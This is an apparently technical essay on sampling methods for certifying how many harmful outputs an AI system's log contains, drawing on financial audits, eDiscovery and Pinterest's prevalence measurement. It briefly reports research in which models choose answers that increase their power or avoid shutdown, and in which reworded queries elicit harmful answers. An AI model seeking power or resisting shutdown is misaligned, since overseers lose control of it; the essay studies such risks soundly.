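The international auditing standard, in the version published by the UK's Financial Reporting Council as *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009), lets auditors extend a sample that has not given a reasonable basis for a conclusion, but does not explain how to evaluate the larger sample. It also lists testing another control or changing other audit work as options. When a sample fails, the PCAOB tells auditors to reconsider their other tests and does not mention extending the sample at that point.

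Under GAO's stricter guidance, an auditor who finds too many deviations and thinks a larger sample might pass should generally consult a sampling specialist before selecting more items. The auditor should not judge the extended sample by the ordinary tables in GAO's manual or by the formulas in some audit software.

By the tables, an auditor may pass a control with no deviations in 45 items or one in 78. Either plan has about a 10% risk of passing a control whose deviation rate is 5%. If the auditor plans on 45 items but responds to a single deviation by checking another 33, and passes the control if those are clean, the risk rises to about 14%.

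For compliance tests, GAO says an auditor who expands a sample instead of drawing an entirely new one should use the random number that selected the original items. For an AI log, the auditor could put all 10,000 outputs in random order before starting and read them in that order, so that nobody can influence which outputs the extension includes.

### When testers choose the cases

In all these methods, the auditor can decide when to stop but still draws each output at random. Many AI testers instead try a few cases, see where the system fails and look for similar failures, often with only 10 to 50 cases in total. Zhou and colleagues examine what such a search can establish.

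A tester who looks for difficult cases cannot establish an average harm rate, but can test the claim that the system performs acceptably on every group of inputs that makes up at least a given share of the total, such as 5%. At each step, the tester picks a group they suspect the system handles badly, draws a random case from it and in effect bets that the system will do badly. If the claim is true, no betting strategy makes money on average. A tester who turns $1 into $20 can therefore reject the claim with a 5% risk of error, regardless of how they chose the groups or when they stopped.

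For example, the medical chatbot in the earlier log produced 500 of the 10,000 outputs, including all 75 harmful ones. Suppose the tester wants to show that some part of the log has a harm rate above 5%, and bets on a rate of 15% for the chatbot. Each harmful output triples the tester's money, and each harmless one reduces it by about 11%. The tester would need roughly 45 chatbot outputs on average to reach $20. But about 15% of the sampled outputs would be harmful, 20 times the rate for the whole log.

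Zhou and colleagues tested the method on an AI pipeline that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The pipeline agreed with human labels 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An automated tester that was not given the categories learned to concentrate on the weak ones. In a separate experiment with simulated failures, a tester given the location of the failure in advance could prove the failure with as few as 15 to 25 cases.

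Passing such a search is much weaker evidence. The method also tests whether the tester's own strategy will find a failure within a set budget of cases, but provably no valid test can usefully answer this before the budget runs out. If the strategy finds no failure, the system has passed only that tester's search. In the experiments, weak testers often passed systems with serious failures. A pass shows that the system is sound everywhere only if the tester would eventually find any failure that exists.

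An auditor of an AI log can use both a random sample and a targeted search for bad parts of the log if they keep the results separate. The certificate is based on the random sample, so outputs from the search should not count toward n, the sample size, or x, the number of harmful outputs in the sample. The auditor should still report what the search finds. If it finds a chatbot with a 15% harm rate, a company could hardly defend a certificate that left it out.

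### Drawing again and repairing the log

Instead of extending a failed sample, a company might discard it and draw a new one. As with trying several seeds, this raises the false-pass risk, to about 23% with five draws. If the company reported only the last sample, the certificate would look normal.

A company can plan for two separate draws by making each one stricter. With about 360 outputs in each draw, the total false-pass risk is 5%. A log with 10 harmful outputs then passes about 91% of the time, as in the two-stage plan, but reviewers read about 470 outputs on average instead of 375 because the company discards the evidence from the first sample.

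Suppose reviewers find one harmful output in a sample of 294, and the company deletes it from the log before the next draw. The upper bound on harmful outputs falls only from 158 to 157, because the deletion leaves the 9,706 unread outputs unchanged. If the log is a record of what users received, the deletion also makes it false.

Repair makes sense when the outputs will still be used, as with a library of prepared answers. When several errors have something in common, the international standard allows the auditor to identify and examine every item with that feature, which is a good way to begin. If the harmful answer gave a wrong dose, the company could check every answer about doses, correct the bad ones and freeze the repaired library as a new log. GAO expects auditors to test management's corrections and to do more work if errors may remain.

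The repaired library needs a new random sample, and the company may need several attempts. If its repairs achieve nothing, each attempt is another chance for a bad library to pass. The company can halve the allowed risk each time, to 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625% and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. For a library of 10,000 answers and a 1% limit, the first three samples would be 361, 427 and 493 answers, and a sample would pass only if none of its answers were harmful. The certificate should give the number of attempts, and it applies only to the repaired library, not to answers that users received before the repair.

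## Can very rare harms be certified without reading most of the log?

Suppose a company has a log of a million outputs and wants to certify that fewer than 100 of them are severely harmful. By the election formula, reviewers must read about 29,500 outputs, or only 3% of the log, and find none severely harmful to keep the risk of a false pass at 5%. At two minutes per output, this takes one person about six months. Using an AI classifier to pick out risky outputs can make a fairly clean log much more likely to pass, but it cannot reduce the number of outputs reviewers must read unless the auditor assumes something about the outputs it does not flag.

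### Reading everything the classifier flags

Suppose the classifier flags 2,000 of the million outputs, and reviewers read all of them and find none harmful. The other 998,000 could still contain 100 harmful outputs. Ruling that out takes a clean random sample of about 29,450 outputs. That is only 60 fewer than without the classifier, so reviewers read more in total.

Any harmful outputs among the 2,000 count toward the limit, which leaves less room for others.

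| Harmful outputs among the 2,000 flagged | Claim to establish about the other 998,000 | Clean sample needed from them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | fewer than 100 harmful | about 29,450 |
| 45 | fewer than 55 | about 52,900 |
| 90 | fewer than 10 | about 258,300 |

(The auditor may choose the sample size after reading the flagged outputs. Reading a whole pile involves no chance, and the sample from the rest is a fresh draw.)

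The classifier does help when the log's harm rate is well below the limit. Suppose the log contains 50 harmful outputs and the classifier flags 45 of them. If reviewers read the flagged outputs and 52,900 others, the log passes 76% of the time because only five harmful outputs remain among the unflagged ones. With a simple random sample of the same total size, the log would pass only 23% of the time, even though the plan could allow one harmful output. Under either method, a log with 100 harmful outputs passes at most 5% of the time. The classifier makes a clean sample more likely, but it doesn't make a clean sample of a given size stronger evidence.

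An auditor who trusted the classifier's sensitivity could draw a stronger conclusion. The classifier found 45 harmful outputs, so the whole log contains fewer than 100 only if the classifier flagged more than 45% of the harmful outputs. An auditor who already believes that it catches 90% can conclude that there are about 50 and skip the sample. If the auditor doubts that figure, they need the sample to test it.

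### Why no search rule does better

Reviewers can't establish anything about the rest of the log by labeling only the flagged items. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove this by supposing that every unflagged item is relevant (here, harmful). The labels on the flagged items would be the same, so any valid upper bound has to allow for that possibility.

A similar argument limits how much an auditor can gain by choosing which unflagged outputs to read. Suppose none of the 998,000 is harmful, and the auditor's rule always passes such a log. The rule can use the classifier's scores in any way and can depend on the labels seen so far. Now suppose that 100 of the labels, chosen at random, are changed to harmful. If the auditor would not have read any of those 100 outputs, the auditor sees the same labels as before, makes the same choices and passes the log. After T readings, the chance of this is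 about (1 − T/998,000)^100. Keeping it at or below 5% takes an average of about 29,450 readings, which is what the simple random sample needs.

The general theorem in the same paper also covers rules that sometimes fail a clean log. Because it uses a simpler approximation, it shows only that this log needs at least about 9,000 readings. But it also shows that the number of readings must grow in proportion to the size of the unflagged pile divided by the number of harmful outputs to rule out.

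The argument is about the worst case, in which the harmful outputs are the ones that the classifier scores as safe. *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (2022) gives a similar example from legal review, in which many documents might mention "chocolates" and the lawyers realize only after substantial reading that the word was code for "bribe." A classifier trained before then would have scored those documents as harmless.

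If a company already uses a safety classifier to block harmful answers, the harmful answers left in its log are mostly ones the classifier missed. Using the same classifier, or a similar one, to choose what reviewers read would therefore steer them away from those answers.

### Elusion tests in legal review

In large lawsuits, software picks out the documents most likely to be relevant and reviewers read those. Lawyers then routinely run an elusion test, which checks a random sample of the rest. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the proportion of relevant documents in the unreviewed population. It describes an "odd fixation" in early practice on samples of 2,399 documents, which are enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. One rule has reviewers stop after 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for each relevant one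 found.

A margin of error of two percentage points is too wide to be useful for rare items. If reviewers sample 2,399 documents from a discarded pile of 998,000 and find none relevant, the pile could still contain about 1,240 relevant ones. The share of the pile that is relevant, called elusion, would then be only 0.12%. But if the search had found 100 relevant documents, those might be only 7% of all the relevant documents. Lawyers call this percentage the recall, or sensitivity, of the search. To certify a recall of 90%, reviewers would have to rule out 12 or more missed documents, which takes a sample of about 220,000 with no relevant documents in it.

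*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) accuses "purveyors and pundits" of grossly exaggerating how accurately samples can estimate recall. It blames the practice of choosing a sample size by its margin of error, which wrongly implies that the recall estimate has the same margin. The calculation above supports this criticism.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari turn the elusion test into an exact certificate. They note that when the sample contains no relevant documents, it is the same as a factory's zero-acceptance plan applied to the discarded pile. In their example, a filter passes 30,000 of 100,000 sentences to reviewers and discards the other 70,000, of which the auditor samples 300. The bounds below have 97.5% confidence.

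| Relevant sentences among the 300 | Upper bound on relevant sentences among the 70,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 853 |
| 1 | 1,287 |
| 2 | 1,668 |

A sample from the whole corpus would need 431 sentences to match the first bound. The filter reduces the sample by about 30%, the share of the corpus it keeps. If it kept 80%, the reduction would be about 80%, but reviewers would have much more to read. A classifier that flags 0.2% of an AI log reduces the sample by 0.2%, which gives the 60 outputs in the earlier example.

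If the company adjusts a filter after seeing the sample's labels, it needs a fresh sample, as it does after repairing a library. It can, however, compare several filters if it lists them in advance. In a second example, three filters keep 15%, 30% and 38% of the corpus, each keeping everything the previous one kept, and missed relevant items must make up at most 1% of the corpus. With 300 clean labels and a third of the 5% risk for each filter, the upper bounds on missed items are 1.16%, 0.95% and 0.84% of the corpus. The company can therefore choose the second filter, so its reviewers don't have to read the extra 8% of the corpus that the third keeps.

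The auditor can even use the full 5% error allowance for every filter by testing from the most inclusive to the narrowest and stopping at the first failure. If one filter misses too much, every narrower filter does too, but the auditor reaches those only after wrongly passing the wider one. The chance of issuing any false certificate is therefore at most 5%.

### Combining bounds across strata

An auditor can also divide the unflagged outputs into groups, called strata, by product, language or classifier score, for example, and draw a random sample from each. Suppose there are ten strata of 99,800 outputs each. Reviewers read 2,946 from each, or 29,460 in total, and find nothing harmful. The upper bound on the number of harmful outputs among all 998,000 depends heavily on how the auditor combines the ten results.

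| Method | Upper bound on harmful outputs |
|---|---|
| Add ten separate upper bounds | 1,750 |
| Combine ten tests by Fisher's method | about 520 |
| Test every way of dividing a given total among the strata | 99 |

*Inference about binary populations from stratified samples* explains all three. The first method gives each stratum a bound of 175 with about 99.5% confidence, so that all ten bounds hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. Their sum is far too high because it allows for a very unlucky sample in every stratum at once.

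For each total K, the other two methods find the division among the strata that best fits the samples. They rule K out if the samples are too unlikely even under that division. Wendell and Schmee's method, in the last row, measures how unlikely a result is using the estimated harm rate for the whole population. It is generally impractical with more than about three strata, but it is easy to use when the samples contain no harmful outputs. If about 2.95% of every stratum is read, the chance of missing all K harmful outputs is about 0.9705^K, however they are divided among the strata.

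Fisher's method multiplies the separate probabilities from each stratum and compares the product with what ten unrelated tests would produce by chance. It is quick for any number of strata and can give the tighter bound when the strata differ a lot, but it does badly here. *Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)* (2018) applies it to election audits.

Stratifying by risk lets reviewers read more where harm is likely, but it works poorly if the harmful outputs are in the low-risk stratum. Suppose the classifier puts 98,000 of the unflagged outputs in a medium-risk stratum and 900,000 in a low-risk one. Reviewers read 20,000 from the first and 9,453 from the second, the same total as in the original plan. If 90 of 100 harmful outputs are in the medium-risk stratum, the chance of missing all 100 is about one in a billion. If all 100 are in the low-risk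 stratum, the chance is 35%. An upper bound that allows for this case is 283 harmful outputs after a clean sample, instead of 99.

For a certificate that holds in the worst case, reviewers must read about 2.95% of every stratum large enough to contain 100 harmful outputs. Reading more of the risky strata improves the chance of catching likely harms, but it does not let reviewers read less elsewhere.

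*SemReuse* (Tran-Truong, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) describes a database system that pools groups of documents to avoid adding separate bounds. The system answers questions such as whether a document is about baseball, and it makes fewer AI calls by reusing answers to related questions. If an earlier search rejected a document as not about sports, the system provisionally rejects it for baseball too. It then draws one random sample from all the rejected groups together and calculates an exact hypergeometric bound on the matches it has missed. If the bound is too high, it checks whole groups one by one in a fixed order, with the error risk divided in advance among the possible stopping points.

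A wrong guess about how two questions are related increases the number of labels needed but does not invalidate the bound. On large labeled collections, the system needed 2.4 to 15.4 times fewer labels than checking every document. But the required sample grows as matches become rarer, so most of that reduction would disappear for very rare harms. In normal use, the labels come from an AI, and the guarantee is only that the results agree with the labels that AI would have given every document.

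Some stratified designs rely on a classifier's predictions. *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review* (2026) is about people checking whether pairs of records refer to the same person or thing. It plans each stratum's sample from the match rate the classifier predicts. A wrong prediction makes the estimate less precise than planned, as with the guessed rate of lyric requests in the Concord case. The paper suggests treating predicted rates below 5% as 5% to keep the sample sizes stable, so the design is not meant for harms at one in 10,000.

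### Sampling in proportion to risk at Pinterest

Instead of forming strata, an auditor can give every output its own chance of selection. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It estimates prevalence, the share of all views that went to content violating a given policy. Each item gets a sampling weight:

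Weight = views^ν × (risk score^γ + ε)

The score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models. In production, ν and γ are both 1, so doubling an item's views doubles its chance of selection, and doubling its risk score nearly doubles that chance. The small constant ε gives every item some chance of selection.

An AI then labels the selected items. Risky items are overrepresented, so the estimate divides each one by its probability of selection p:

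Estimated prevalence = sum of (views × label ÷ p) ÷ sum of (views ÷ p)

The label is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. An item with ten times the usual chance of selection counts a tenth as much, so the estimated harm rate is right on average, apart from a small error that shrinks as the sample grows.

In three policy areas, using the risk score increased the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 compared with weighting by views alone. In a simulation with 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were violations, using the score narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%.

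Relying more heavily on the score can make the estimate less precise. With γ = 4, violations made up a fifth of the simulated sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with γ = 1, because a few items with low scores and huge correction factors dominated the estimate. Pinterest monitors this problem with the effective sample size, (sum of a)² ÷ (sum of a²), where a is an item's views divided by p. This equals the actual sample size when all the a's are equal. At γ = 4, it was about 1% of the actual sample size.

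### Precise on average, unreliable in the worst case

Pinterest mainly wants to track changes over time, so estimates that are precise on average suit its purpose. A certificate's guarantee must hold for any log the auditor might face.

Suppose a classifier gives 10,000 of the million outputs in the AI log a weight of 1 and the other 990,000 a weight of 0.01. The auditor makes 10,000 draws with replacement, with probability proportional to weight, so about half come from the high-weight group. The table shows the results for a log with 100 harmful outputs.

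| Weights of the 100 harmful outputs | Average number of harmful draws | Standard deviation of the estimate of K | Chance of no harmful draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 50 | 14 | almost 0% |
| Half 1, half 0.01 | 25 | 100 | almost 0% |
| All 0.01 | 0.5 | 141 | 60% |
| Equal weights for the whole log | 1 | 100 | 37% |

If the classifier recognizes all the harmful outputs, the estimate is about seven times as precise as with equal weights. If it recognizes only half of them, this advantage disappears, and the auditor would probably not notice. In 78% of samples, none of the 50 low-weight harmful outputs turns up, and the estimate of K is around 50 instead of the true 100, with a typical 95% interval of 30 to 70. In the other samples, each draw of a low-weight harmful output adds 199 to the estimate. The estimate is right on average, but the "95%" interval contains the true value less than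 a quarter of the time.

The effective sample size is about 5,100 in all of the first three rows because its formula does not use the labels, so it can't be used to detect the problem. If the sample contains no harmful outputs, the standard formula gives an interval from zero to zero.

When Dobi and colleagues simulated a deteriorating risk score, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the intervals became 27% to 63% wider. The effective sample size barely changed, which is why Pinterest also monitors the number of violations found. Even in the worst of these tests, very few violations had scores near zero, so the simulation provides little evidence about a group of violations that the classifier cannot recognize.

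*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses confidence sequences to estimate what fraction of a company's recorded money is misstated. An AI's predictions influence which transactions the auditor checks, but the estimate remains valid even if those predictions are worthless. Good predictions shorten the audit, and the method relies less and less on useless ones.

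The guarantee comes from the betting argument behind confidence sequences. An auditor who bets that harm is rare loses the most when an output with a tiny chance of selection turns out to be harmful, so each bet must be small enough to survive that loss. If the classifier makes some outputs very unlikely to be drawn, the bets must be tiny, and each harmless draw adds very little evidence. The worst-case guarantee still holds, but the classifier saves the auditor much less reading.

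Financial auditors can safely concentrate on large transactions without trusting an AI, because in this method a $10 transaction can contribute at most $10 of misstatement. Pinterest similarly knows how many views each item received. In a chatbot log where each answer went to one user, every output counts equally, so concentrating on the riskiest outputs means relying on a risk score, which is only a prediction.

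### Assumptions that reduce the reading

A company that cannot read 29,500 outputs can still make a weaker statement that depends on an explicit assumption. The table lists some options for the log of a million outputs and the limit of 100 harmful ones.

| Assumption | Outputs to read | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 29,500 | Not needed |
| 300,000 outputs are exact copies of a refusal that reviewers have judged harmless | about 20,660 | Compare the texts by computer |
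| Harm can occur only in 50,000 identifiable outputs, such as those about medicines | about 1,475 | Sample the other 950,000 |
| The classifier flags at least half the harmful outputs, and reviewers find fewer than 50 in the flagged pile | the 2,000 flagged | Plant harmful outputs, or sample the unflagged pile |

The exact copies are the easiest to handle, because a computer can check all of them. This works only if the definition of harmful depends on the answer alone, since a refusal could be harmful to someone who needs urgent help. The assumption about medicines is much riskier. A sample of 3,000 from the other 950,000 would probably reveal a common kind of harm there, but even if the sample contained no harmful outputs, there could still be about 950 in that group.

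Planting harmful outputs is the easiest way to test a classifier. In the example with 45 harmful outputs in the flagged pile, the company needs to show that the classifier catches more than 45% of harmful outputs. If it catches each one independently and with the same probability, four planted outputs, all flagged, are enough for 95% confidence. They would then replace a sample of 52,900, but only if they are as easy to recognize as the real harmful outputs. Planting more does not help if the testers think of the same kinds of harm as the people who trained the classifier.

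Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari suggest stress-testing the filter with altered versions of relevant items, such as paraphrases or misspellings. If the auditor tests one variant of each of 300 relevant items and the filter catches them all, then on average at most 1.22% of such variants escape, with 97.5% confidence. The result applies only to the kinds of alteration tested. The 300 items must also be a random sample of all relevant items, including those that the filter misses. A log with 100 harmful outputs has too few for this test, and finding even one by random sampling takes about 10,000 readings on average.

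The best test of risk-weighted sampling is a separate sample that ignores the risk scores. Whenever Pinterest updates its risk model, it checks that the old and new scores give similar estimates, and it can also sample with γ = 0, which leaves the score out. Comparing two scores can miss a blind spot that both models share. Sampling without scores avoids this problem, but if one output in 10,000 is harmful, it would need tens of thousands of labels to reveal a blind spot, which is the reading Pinterest hoped to avoid.

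## Does a certificate for the log say anything about future outputs?

A certificate covers only the outputs in the log. Extending it to future outputs requires assuming that they will come from the same process, with the same model, instructions and mix of users, and even then the claim is weaker than the one about the log.

If reviewers read all 10,000 outputs in a log and correctly label every one harmless, the log's harm rate is exactly zero. But a process that makes each output harmful with probability 0.03%, independently of the others, would still produce a log with no harmful outputs about 5% of the time. The 95% upper bound on the process's harm probability is therefore about 0.03%.

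At that probability, the next 10,000 outputs would include three harmful ones on average. The hypergeometric distribution also gives a bound for the next log itself. If nothing changes between the two logs, the first is like a random half of the combined 20,000 outputs. A random half misses four harmful outputs 6.2% of the time and five 3.1% of the time, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the next log will contain at most four. (By Mood's theorem, the first log would provide no information about the second if somebody already knew the harm probability.)

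### Type A and type B curves

Quality engineers draw two operating characteristic curves for the same sampling plan, which the SAS statistical software manual page *Types of Sampling Plans* calls type A and type B. A type A curve gives the chance that a lot passes, given the number of defective items in it, and uses the hypergeometric distribution. A type B curve gives the chance that a lot from a process passes, given the probability that the process makes a defective item, and uses the binomial distribution. Lot size does not affect the type B curve because, when outputs are independent, a random sample of n outputs from the lot is equivalent to n outputs taken directly from the process.

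The table shows both curves for two ways of testing a log of 10,000 outputs against a 1% limit. The first is the zero-acceptance plan, and the second is to read every output and pass the log if at most 99 are harmful.

| Harm rate of the log or process | Read 294: type A (log) | Read 294: type B (process) | Read all: type A (log) | Read all: type B (process) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 6.7% | 7.0% | 100% | 84% |
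| 1.0% | 5.0% | 5.2% | 0% | 49% |
| 1.1% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 0% | 16% |
| 1.2% | 2.7% | 2.9% | 0% | 3% |

Although a log at the limit never passes when every output is read, 49% of the logs from a process at the limit do pass, because they happen to contain fewer than 100 harmful outputs.

For the small sample, the two curves are almost the same. Ruling out a 1% harm probability for the process takes 299 outputs, compared with 294 for ruling out a 1% harm rate in the log. The bigger difference is that the type A figure depends only on how the auditor drew the sample, while the type B figure also depends on assumptions about how the process behaves. *Statistical Quality Control* calls the binomial curve "correct in principle" for lots from a statistically controlled process, meaning one whose results vary only by chance. Nobody has shown that a chatbot with changing users is such a process.

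The two curves are easy to mix up. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, designs a plan for a lot of 500 in which inspectors check 51 items and allow up to five defective ones. The plan should pass a lot with 15% defective items at most 20% of the time. The chapter then checks the plan with a software function that uses the binomial, and the software reports that the plan misses this target because the chance is 20.3%. But that figure is for a process. For the lot of 500, the exact chance is about 19%, so the plan meets its target.

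### Enumerative and analytic studies

*On Probability As a Basis For Action* (Deming, 1975) makes a similar distinction based on what people intend to do with the result. An enumerative study supports action on the collection studied, such as deciding what to pay for a shipload of ore after testing samples from it. An analytic study supports action on the process, such as choosing which variety of wheat to plant in future.

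Deming distinguishes enumerative from analytic problems by asking whether examining everything would settle the question. A full count settles how many items in a lot are defective, which is an enumerative problem, but even complete data on last week's product would not settle the analytic problem of how to make next week's. Deming credits Dodge and Romig with recognizing the distinction in their 1944 book of sampling tables, though they didn't use these names.

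Whether to keep the chatbot running next month is an analytic question, unlike the enumerative question of whether a log contains fewer than 100 harmful outputs. Deming held that nobody can compute the risk of a wrong decision in an analytic problem, because there are no data on future conditions. The 0.03% bound above is compatible with his view because it is conditional on nothing changing, and his point is that statistics cannot supply the probability that this condition will hold.

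Applying a certificate for the log to future outputs requires knowledge of the subject. Deming describes two years of tests for a railway, which found little correlation between the number of loaded cars in a train and the weight of iron ore pellets per car. The result was useful for planning only because the engineers and accountants were confident the next years would be similar.

An airline once wrote to Deming that nine of its new aircraft would complete 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" before entering service. Deming asked how past tests could cover all future conditions, and resolved to make experts specify in advance the range of conditions they would test. An AI company making a claim about its process could likewise specify the model version, the languages, the kinds of users and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation).

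### Dropping the finite-population correction

When reviewers read the whole log, the finite-population correction reduces the standard error to zero. That is right for the log's harm rate, K/N, but wrong for p, the harm probability of the process. The sample's harm rate can differ from p for two reasons: the sample differs from the log, and the log differs from what the process produces on average. If outputs are independent, the two variances are

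Sample around the log's harm rate: p(1 − p) × (1/n − 1/N)

Log's harm rate around p: p(1 − p)/N

The sample's harm rate can differ from the process's harm rate, p, because reviewers read only n of the log's outputs and because the log is itself a sample of what the process could produce. The variance from the first source is the usual one with the finite population correction, averaged over all the logs the process could produce. Adding the variance from the second source gives p(1 − p)/n, the formula without the correction. Reading more of the log reduces only the first variance, and the second remains even after a complete reading. If reviewers read all 10,000 outputs and find 100 harmful, the log's harm rate is exactly 1%, but the 95% range for the process's harm rate is about 0.8% to 1.2%.

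Survey statisticians sometimes call the process a superpopulation, according to *Sample survey theory and methods*. A guide on ReStore, a website about research methods, uses a survey of Scottish guesthouses as an example. The correction is appropriate for estimating how many tourists the guesthouses could accommodate in 2004, but not for finding out whether seaside guesthouses tend to be fuller if the answer is meant to help plan for later years.

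Hospital ratings raise the same issue. A small hospital may have so few eligible patients that a survey includes nearly all of them, and the finite population correction then makes its rating look very precise. Elliott, Zaslavsky and Cleary (2006), in *Are Finite Population Corrections Appropriate When Profiling Institutions?*, argue that this misrepresents how reliable the rating is. A patient choosing a hospital wants to know how it will treat future patients, just as someone choosing a chatbot wants to know about its future outputs.

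Leaving out the finite population correction is enough for a simple random sample, but Korn and Graubard (1998), in *Variance Estimation for Superpopulation Parameters*, show that it gives the wrong variance for stratified samples and for samples drawn with probability proportional to size. In a stratified AI log, for instance, the usual formula treats the share of medical questions as fixed, although that share may be larger next month.

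### What changes after the log closes

The model itself may change. OpenAI's 88 million older conversations predate a filter against reproducing protected text, so even an exact count of the copied articles in them would poorly predict how often ChatGPT copied articles afterwards. Replacing the model with a new version can change the outputs far more than adding a filter does.

The system prompt may also change. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts that gave a Claude model different personalities and jobs in fields such as sales and medicine. They measured how likely the model was to choose answers that would increase its power or keep it from being shut down. They assumed that each new system prompt is another chance for such behavior to appear.

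New users will word their requests differently, and wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had an AI rewrite each of a set of harmful queries in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the rewording most likely to get a harmful answer. If 100 users chose that rewording, the next log would contain about 28 harmful answers, seven times the bound of four that followed from a log with no harmful answers.

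Some people look for wordings that produce harmful outputs and reuse the ones that work. Once somebody shares such a wording, harmful outputs are no longer independent and the harm rate can rise within hours. A random sample of last month's log cannot measure this risk, because the wording may not have existed then.

### One recorded answer per prompt

Even if none of these things changes, a log usually has only one answer to each prompt, and the model might have given another. For example, two logs of 10,000 prompts might each have 100 harmful answers. In one, 100 prompts always lead to a harmful answer and the rest never do. In the other, every prompt has a 1% chance of leading to one. If the company ran all the prompts again, it would get exactly 100 harmful answers in the first case and typically between 80 and 120 in the second. Blocking the 100 prompts that led to harmful answers would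 fix the problem only in the first case, but the two logs can look identical.

*Estimation uncertainty in repeated finite populations* (Sancibrián, 2024) studies problems like this, where the quantity of interest can remain unobserved even if the sample includes the entire population. Ordinary standard errors are then generally too large, and repeated measurements make it possible to correct them. For an AI log, those measurements would be additional answers to the same prompts.

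Angell and colleagues did this on a large scale. They gave 313 harmful queries to five small models trained to refuse them, and collected 10,000 answers per query from each model. Another AI judged whether each answer was harmful. For comparison, they collected one "greedy" answer per query, which the model produces by always choosing the most likely next piece of text.

| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
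|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of queries with a harmful answer rises by a factor of 6 to 60. This count treats a query with one harmful answer in 10,000 the same as one with thousands, so the increase does not mean that a log understates the harm rate by the same factor. The judge's mistakes also accumulate. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers at random, it would flag at least one of 10,000 answers for 63% of completely safe queries. Its error rate on Olmo-3-7B must have been lower than that, but some of the increase could still come from false alarms.

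A log with one random answer per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the average harm probability for its mix of prompts. It cannot show which prompts are risky, and it is unlikely to reveal very rare harms. If each output has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, a log of 10,000 outputs has a 99% chance of containing no harmful ones. At that rate, a service that generates a billion outputs a day would produce about 1,000 harmful ones.

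### Measuring the model directly

Drawing 10,000 answers per query takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues also tested importance sampling, which needs fewer answers. They altered the model's internal activations so that it gave harmful answers much more often. They then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, much as Pinterest corrects for oversampling risky items. With 500 answers, they could estimate harm probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires a reliable judge and access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior.

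Jones and colleagues forecast how likely the worst query in a large deployment is to produce an unwanted behavior. They first estimate this likelihood, called the elicitation probability p, for each test query. They then convert the ten highest values to scores of −log(−log p). These scores tend to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so the researchers extend the line to larger deployments. For example, they can use the increase from the riskiest 1% to the riskiest 0.1% of 1,000 queries to predict how risky the worst of 100,000 queries will be.

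The researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 queries, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. That is impressive for such a small test, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a certificate. The method also needs either many answers to each query or the probability the model assigns to a particular answer, and it assumes that future queries resemble the test queries. The researchers acknowledge that attackers adapt and that users put models to new uses.

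*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* bounds the harm probability for a single prompt more rigorously. A model builds an answer piece by piece, so the probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. The method searches the tree of possible answers for harmful ones and adds up their probabilities. It never counts an answer twice but may miss some, so the total is guaranteed to be a lower bound on the harm probability.

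In one experiment, a small Llama model had to list Python packages for hacking a neighbor's Wi-Fi, and the researchers counted an answer as harmful if it named any of three packages. Ordinary sampling with the same computing budget as the search found no harmful answers and gave a 95% upper bound of 9.2% on the probability of one. The search proved that this probability was at least 1 in 23 million. Harm is therefore possible, but its true probability could be anywhere between these bounds. A certificate needs the upper bound, which still comes from ordinary sampling.

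An auditor who has only a log cannot use these methods, because they all require running the model again or knowing the probabilities behind its answers. A company that expects questions about its process should therefore keep a working copy of the model version and system prompt that produced the log.

### When the log is the right thing to certify

Liability, disclosure and remedy depend on what the system actually sent to its users. Someone who received a dangerous answer is no better off if the model was very unlikely to give it. Similarly, in Deming's census example, a state's representation in Congress depends on how many people live there, regardless of why they do.

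Suppose a company agrees to pay $1,000 for each harmful output in the log of 10,000. If a random sample of 294 contains no harmful outputs, the company can say with 95% confidence that it owes at most $99,000. This bound requires no assumption about independence or future users, and the finite-population correction is appropriate. The bound remains valid after the company retires the model, when a claim about the process would be of little use.

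The certificate does not show who should receive the money, so the company may still have to read the rest of the log. But the bound can help it decide how much to set aside and whether reading all of it is worthwhile.

A log certificate becomes misleading when a company uses it to advertise the next version. For example, a company might certify that fewer than 1% of the answers its chatbot gave in March were harmful, then advertise that the chatbot gives harmful answers less than 1% of the time. The second claim is about the process that produces the answers, not just the March log, and most customers would probably not notice the difference.

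### Building a claim from a series of logs

A single certificate doesn't show how much the harm rate varies over time. NIST's engineering statistics handbook describes individual sampling plans as one-shot tests of short-run effects. A series of certified logs can show whether the process has been stable.

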